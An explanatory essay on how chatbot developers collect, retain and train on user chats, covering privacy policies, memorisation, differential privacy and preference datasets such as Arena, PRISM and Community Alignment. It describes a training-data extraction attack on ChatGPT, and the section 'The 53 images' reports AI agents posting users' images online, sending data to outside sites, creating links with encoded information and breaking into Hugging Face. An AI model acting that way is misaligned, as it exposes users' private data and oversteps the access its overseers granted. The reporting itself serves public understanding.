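People may also read the chats. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful and suggest better ones. If a user deletes a chat that a reviewer has read, Google still keeps a copy, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review. Removing the account name doesn't always hide the user's identity. King and colleagues cite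 reporters who spoke to contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user from chats they were shown.

Chatbot companies usually exclude business customers' data from training by default, unlike consumers' data. OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or its API unless the organisation opts in, and Anthropic and Microsoft also exclude business accounts from their consumer training terms. A bank can refuse to buy a chatbot that might learn from its files, while a single consumer has no such leverage. But when a shop uses Meta's AI to answer customers, Meta can see the conversation and may use the messages to improve its AI.

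OpenAI may keep a chat after the user deletes it if the company has already separated it from the user's account, or needs it for security or legal reasons. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats as possible evidence in copyright suits by the New York Times and others. The order lasted several months.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other large American developers, trained on consumers' chats with Claude only if those users had explicitly agreed, for example by sending feedback. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would ask all users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days.

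New users choose whether to allow model training on their chats when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up window announcing new terms, with a large "Accept" button. A switch for model training appeared below the button in smaller print, already set to "on". Existing users could postpone the decision, but they had to decide by a deadline to keep using Claude. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reported a deadline of September 28, which Anthropic later moved to October 8.

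Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes this as "giving users the choice". Critics objected that someone in a hurry could click "Accept" and agree to training without noticing the switch, which was preset to on. Both descriptions are accurate, and Anthropic did more than most companies by making every existing user go through the screen.

The default setting can greatly affect how many users share their chats. Suppose 20% of users want to share, 30% don't, and 50% click whatever is quickest. Anthropic would get chats from 20% of users if the switch started off and from 70% if it started on. Anthropic could have found out what the 50% wanted by showing two equally prominent buttons with neither selected.

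The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed. Anthropic may use an entire conversation, so someone who returns to a year-old chat to ask one more question can make everything in it available for training.

Anthropic says the longer retention supports model development and safety work. A chat from 2025 could also go into several generations of models before 2030, and somebody could steal the stored copy at any time during those five years. Anthropic stores these copies without direct identifiers. Users can later turn the setting off, which keeps both old and new chats out of future training but doesn't affect training runs already in progress or models already trained.

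### Six developers' privacy policies

King and colleagues studied the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, and took account of Anthropic's later change. They collected 28 documents by following the links in each company's main privacy policy and by opening an account with each chatbot to find any documents that appeared only there. They labelled passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels.

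The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Four seem to include children's chats, and some companies keep chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training. The companies' main policies often omitted important details. A user would have had to read six documents to learn what the researchers found about OpenAI alone.

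The evidence for these conclusions varies by company. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The finding on children is partly an inference. Google said it would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, but for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers reasoned that a company that lets teenagers open accounts and doesn't mention treating them differently probably trains on their chats.

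A policy also records what a company allows itself to do, which may be more than it does. Companies mostly write that they "may" use chats, and King and colleagues assume that they do unless the company rules it out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but it doesn't show what share of chats a company trains on or what it does with them. The companies could settle this by publishing the figures.

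Some details appear to have changed since. The researchers understood that, in May 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. According to Microsoft's FAQ for the older Copilot app, training now includes uploaded images and files, after steps such as blurring faces.

### Meta's use of chats for advertising

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts it shows them. Someone who asks the chatbot about hiking may see ads for boots. The chat serves as implicit feedback, much as a click or a like on a hiking post does. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects in this way. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

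Elsewhere, people can opt out only by not using Meta AI, according to *The social media giant just monetized your chatbot interactions*. The article quotes Hayden Davis of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who argues that no fully informed consumer would willingly agree. That is probably too strong, since WildChat's volunteers traded their conversations for free access, though they had a clear offer and could turn it down.

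Excluding sensitive subjects also protects users less than it seems to because, as with Facebook Likes, harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive facts. Someone who never mentions a pregnancy might ask about ginger tea, loose trousers and a quieter bedroom, and then see ads for prams.

Other companies have different policies on using chats for advertising. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations with advertisers. Microsoft can use Copilot chats to personalise ads but lets users turn that off.

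### How a model can repeat its training text

A language model can learn a passage from its training data well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Getting the model to reproduce the passage is called extraction. Microsoft tells users that its models learn general relationships in language and do not store the original training data, which is true in the sense that a model contains no file of conversations that somebody could open.

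Memorisation follows from how models learn to predict the next token, and a modest improvement in prediction can make a model much more likely to repeat a long passage. To repeat a 50-token passage, a model must choose the right token 50 times in a row. If it gives each correct token a 90% probability, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). At 99% per token, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

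Each time a passage appears in the training data, training makes the model slightly more likely to generate it. One study found that models trained on web text generated a passage about 1,000 times as often, on average, when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Larger models memorise more of the same data, and prompting a model with a longer quotation from the original makes it easier to extract the rest.

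The best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot was in 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes began writing out training text, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries. The chatbot had shown no sign of this in ordinary use, so a developer that checked only normal conversations would have missed it.

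More recent measurements have mostly used books, since researchers can compare the output with the original. In 2025 a team found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. It had memorised very little of most other books. Harry Potter is quoted widely on the web, so the model had probably seen many of those passages repeatedly.

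An ordinary chat is much less exposed than a famous novel, because it probably appears in the training data only once. Text that a person repeats across chats is more exposed. Someone who pastes emails into a chatbot every day may include a signature with the same name, address and phone number hundreds of times. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, but this may not catch these chats, because only the signature is the same.

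The risk also depends on how the developer uses the chat. A chatbot trained to imitate a conversation learns to produce its words. A reward model trained on the same conversation outputs only a score, so it cannot recite the text, although its scores might still reveal that the conversation was in its training data.

### Filters, noise and training on the phone

The simplest protection is to remove personal details before training. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers, and postal and email addresses, among other things. A program can find most of these because they have a recognisable form, but it will struggle with "I'm the only vet on the island and I've started drinking at work", which contains no name but identifies the writer to anyone who knows the island. Removing every revealing detail would also remove much of what makes real chats useful, such as the local references that Microsoft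 wants its models to learn.

Differential privacy limits how much any one contribution can affect the trained model. Take two collections of chats, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes your data and the other doesn't. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The inequality must hold whichever collection contains your data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose training without your chats has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that recites your phone number. With ε at 2, adding your chats could raise that chance to at most e² (about 7.4) in a million, plus δ.

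To achieve this, the developer calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds random noise. The noise hides whether any one example was used. It also hides patterns that only a few examples contain, so the model learns less about rare subjects and small groups of people. Making up for the noise takes much more computation.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy at an ε of 2 and found no detectable memorisation. But by Google's own comparison, the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

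The guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution. VaultGemma's applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If someone's secret appears in five sequences, the limit on ε for all five together is 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. A guarantee covering everything one person writes would suit chat data better, but some people write thousands of messages, so the developer would have to discard much of their data or add much more noise.

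Federated learning keeps the original data on users' devices. A company sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it on its owner's data, and the phones send back only the changes to the parameters. The company averages these changes and repeats the process. Google has used this method to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard. The changes can reveal what someone typed, so developers often combine federated learning with encryption, differential privacy or both.

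Federated learning would be expensive for the largest chatbots and would add little privacy. The models are far too big to train on a phone, and the company has to receive each message anyway to answer it. Federated learning also stops developers from reading the data, which makes it harder to remove spam, attacks and hostile feedback. It makes more sense for small models that run entirely on the device.

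### The 53 images

A stored chat can leak without any model memorising it. In the summer of 2025, Google and other search engines listed conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through links. After a backlash, OpenAI removed the feature that allowed this. King and colleagues found that Amazon also let search engines index shared Nova chats, with the user's name removed. In these cases users had chosen to share their chats, but not with the whole internet.

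On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. Axios reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) that the agents sent data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The links were not publicly listed, but anyone with a link could presumably open it.

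*OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the leak "not an appropriate use of this data". OpenAI had already removed account details from the data and run a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. It said it could not trace the images to accounts, which protects the users' identities but also suggests that it could not notify the affected users. By late September, it had persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of the images.

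The public account doesn't explain how particular agents got the images or why they posted them. The images might have been part of the agents' task, or the agents might have found them elsewhere in the same systems. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents had reportedly also created nearly a million links containing encoded information, but this doesn't establish a motive for posting the images. OpenAI would not say when the leak happened. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, it also would not say whether the images showed identifiable people or were AI-generated.

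Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that a model memorised the images and reproduced them, so differential privacy, which limits what a trained model reveals, would probably not have prevented the leaks. Keeping the images away from agents with internet access would have prevented them. OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added new safeguards following its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

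The consent setting determined whose images were at risk, though no user could have had this use in mind. Users who left "Improve the model for everyone" on had allowed OpenAI to train on their photographs, which were then stored in systems that experimental agents could access.

### The case for using chats, and what users know

Developers argue that chats improve their products for everyone. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says chats help models solve people's actual problems. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* argues that consumer chats are more varied than the company's other data and can teach a model colloquial phrases. Anthropic also argues that real conversations help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats by mistake.

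The safety argument is perhaps the most convincing, since simulated users may not behave like real scammers. The general claim is plausible too, though the experiments with public chat logs found only small or mixed gains from what users had said. None of this shows that sharing has to be the default. A company could ask people to contribute, explain what they would get in return, and accept that fewer would do so. The digital rights group EFF accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that more data tends to make these tools more useful, but argues that people should always be able to refuse.

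The best argument for training on users' conversations by default is that people who volunteer may be unusual, so a chatbot trained only on their conversations would suit them better than it suits other people. But the current default also leaves out business accounts and people careful enough to change their settings.

It also relies on many people not knowing about it. In a survey of 3,270 British adults in 2024, most regular chatbot users were unaware that companies could train on their data and that they could opt out. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them. Among those who had heard of AI, 81% expected companies to use AI in ways that would make people uncomfortable with how their information was handled, although 62% also thought it could make life easier. Pew didn't ask about training on chats, so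 its figures measure general distrust, not how many people would refuse if a chatbot asked them plainly.

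## Whose preferences are counted: PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena

People drop out of the training signal at three stages. Some never use the service, most users never give feedback (at Meta AI, about one answer in a thousand gets a heart), and opt-outs and business contracts then exclude others. This would do little harm if the people who dropped out wanted the same things as those who remained.

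Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users. For a certain kind of question, 60% of them prefer answer A, which is short, and 40% prefer answer B, which is long and full of headings. But only 1% of the people who prefer A ever vote, compared with 3% of those who prefer B, perhaps because B appeals to enthusiasts who enjoy rating chatbots. A therefore gets 60 votes and B gets 120, two-thirds of the total. A chatbot trained on these votes gives everyone long answers.

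Collecting more votes doesn't help. With 180 votes, B's share is between 60% and 74%, using the usual margin of error. With ten million users and 180,000 votes, the range narrows to between 66.4% and 66.9%. The developer would have a very precise estimate of what voters want but would still be wrong about what users as a whole prefer. If the developer instead picked 100 users at random and got all of them to answer, a majority would choose A about 97% of the time.

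### Votes from volunteers

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023, relies on volunteers. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

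*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into one score per model. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The number of votes has since passed ten million. The site is now a business called Arena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluations bring in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

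The votes are reasonably careful. When graduate students fact-checked a sample of the answers, they agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But careful voters can still have different preferences from most people. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, much like the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's volunteers also tend to be people already interested in AI. The paper adds that visitors may be testing the models with short prompts instead of trying to get something done.

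### The dispute over Arena's data

Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors type. A company that runs its own model can keep the prompts sent to it, so companies with many models that are shown often collect the most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of two million comparisons to estimate how much data each company received. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Meta tested 27 unpublished versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. This gave it extra data and let it choose which score to publish.

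To test how useful the data was, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
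|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge got slightly worse, so the models had learned something fairly specific to Arena. One likely reason is that visitors repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena, which operates it, disputed several of their claims. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight ones, and that the correct figure is 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

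LMArena also says that any company can test as many versions as the site has room for. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. This is a fair response to the concern about scores, but it is weaker on data, because a company testing 27 versions collects prompts through all of them and a small lab doesn't have that many to test.

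LMArena correctly replies that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style data, a doubt that also applied to Meta's heart predictor.

LMArena promised some changes. If a company tests more than ten versions of a model in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 fresh votes.

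### PRISM: linking ratings to people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. Each person filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

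The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since the order of the top ten models also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, Americans as a whole tended to like the model less than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the average for the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group, but people who weren't white were worse off.

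No model suited everyone. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of beating three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% for a pure guess. Some of its losses may not reflect a settled preference for another model, because even a good model sometimes gives a poor answer.

PRISM includes only English speakers who did paid online tasks, and its sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

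### Community Alignment: changing what people can choose

Votes only record people's preferences among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the votes can't show that anyone wanted a religious one. X's feed has the same problem with interests it never tests.

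The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured the size of this gap. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers, three of them selected to express different values. The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from a concern with security to self-expression.

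People in every country were spread widely across both scales, but the 21 models tested were not. When they answered in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular, self-expressive side, and the researchers concluded that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

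The 41% is a rough figure. The researchers found the lowest score any model had on each scale and counted everyone at or above both scores as matched. This includes people far above both, even if no model was close to them. It leaves out anyone just below either score, and most people were near the middle. The main analysis also excluded choices of the fourth answer, which Llama had written without special instructions, so it provides little evidence of how many people were happy with an ordinary reply.

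Still, this is much better evidence about recent models than the study that made the question well known. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of American demographic groups, but the models it tested are long out of date.

Asking a model for several answers separately rarely produces much variety. If it gives a religious reply 4% of the time, only about 15% of sets of four will contain one. Across the models in the study, an average of about 15% of sets contained a traditional answer. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked for all the answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

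They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely moved towards a chosen value, while models trained on varied sets beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that a model can learn such preferences from varied data, but not that people liked the trained models better, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results.

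### What an average hides

Even a perfect sample doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. Suppose that when someone mentions a bereavement, 80% of users always prefer a secular reply and 20% always prefer a religious one. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the secular reply higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

Now suppose that every user prefers the secular reply on four days out of five. The votes still split 80–20. A chatbot that always gives the secular reply now suits everybody most of the time, whereas in the first population it fails the same fifth of users every time. A reward model trained on the pooled votes can't distinguish the two cases, so it treats the minority's consistent preference as noise. Training a chatbot on that reward then makes the religious reply rarer for everyone.

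The reward model can do better if the conversation contains a clue about the user. For example, it may learn that people who mention their church prefer the religious reply, but this doesn't help a believer who never mentions it.

A vote also doesn't record how strongly the person prefers an answer. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few find it offensive, that answer still wins. PRISM's sliders record some of this strength, although one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

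### Counting some votes more

Pollsters deal with skewed samples by reweighting, or giving more weight to people from groups that rarely respond. In the opening example, counting each vote for B as a third of a vote would restore the true 60–40 split. But the developer doesn't know that B's supporters vote three times as often, and can only weight by things it knows, such as age.

This works if age explains the difference, for instance because young people both prefer B and vote more, but not if B's supporters vote more at every age. In that case, if 60% of both young and old people prefer A, B still gets two-thirds of the votes in each group, so weighting by age can't change the total. Reweighting also requires personal details that many users would rather not give a chatbot company.

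Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models and reweighted the results to match the census. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Ratings from a service with mostly young users could therefore put a different model first than ratings from the general population would.

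Ranks can exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the models had nearly equal scores. The researchers all work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers' votes aren't good enough. Prolific's own participants chose to sign up for paid studies, and census weights can't correct for that self-selection.

### A model for each group, or for each person

A developer could train a separate reward model for each group, so that people outside the group can't outvote it. This preserves a minority's preference if the developer has chosen the right groups. But each model has less data to learn from, and people belong to several groups at once. Petrova and colleagues handled overlapping membership by giving each chatbot one general score and adding adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. People in the same group also disagree. Zhang and colleagues found a wide range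 of preferences within every country, so a single French reward model would average away minority preferences within France.

Personalisation avoids having to choose which groups' preferences to count. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 comparisons from Arena to estimate how much users' tastes differ on things like accuracy, length and tables. They then simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows the one that suits the user best. A service that used only the prompt to choose would beat the best single model's answer 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's tastes would beat it 65% of the time. Telling the best single model about those tastes worked about as well and needed only one answer.

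These are predictions from a statistical model, not choices by real users. The service also has to learn each person's tastes before it can personalise answers. In the simulation, 40 comparisons per person closed 58% of the gap between knowing only the prompt and knowing the user too. Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each. At Meta AI's average rate, someone would have to read 40,000 answers to give 40 hearts. Personalisation from feedback therefore helps people who give a lot of feedback, while everyone else gets answers suited to the average user. It also gives more flattery to people who reward it, as the simulated users did in the study by Williams and colleagues.

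### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another approach is to look for answers that opposing groups both accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes perhaps the simplest rule, which ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least. If 90% of one group and 20% of another approve of an answer, it scores 20. An answer with 60% and 55% approval scores 55 and ranks higher, even if the first group is much larger. The weakness is that even a small group can give any answer a low score by rejecting it.

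X uses a subtler version for Community Notes, the short corrections and explanations that volunteers write under posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it publicly only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

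Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the program finds whatever viewpoints best explain the pattern of votes; X doesn't label anyone as left or right.

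In an invented example, μ is 0.2, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and each rater is at −1 or +1 on the scale.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Position, f_n | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Predicted rating from someone at −1 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Predicted rating from someone at +1 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

If nine in ten raters are at −1, note A has a higher average than note B, 0.77 against 0.66. But X shows only notes with an i_n of at least 0.40, so it would show only note B. Extra votes from the side that already likes note A would mostly confirm its appeal to that side. The fitting procedure reinforces this by penalising large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it attributes votes to a note's general helpfulness mainly when viewpoint can't explain them.

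There is some evidence that the approach works. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the programme, reports a survey in which people of different politics found the selected notes more helpful than notes chosen by a method that ignored viewpoints. In 2021, Meta began favouring comments that diverse users approved of. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta's internal experiments had found that this reduced views of bullying comments.

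The drawback is that an accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes it. By 2026 the programme had about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes a rule for publishing more notes sooner. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X also measures viewpoint on a single scale. A minority that disagrees with the majority in ways that scale doesn't capture gets little protection.

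Chatbots present a further difficulty because a private answer usually has one reader, while thousands of people can rate the same note. A developer would have to show the same answers to many people, as Zhang and colleagues did for their 2,582 prompts, and train a model to predict how people with different views would rate new ones. This seems most useful where everyone has to share one default, such as how a chatbot describes the abortion debate to someone it knows nothing about. It seems less useful for a reply to a grieving person, which nobody else has to share, because wording that both believers and atheists accept may not comfort either group.
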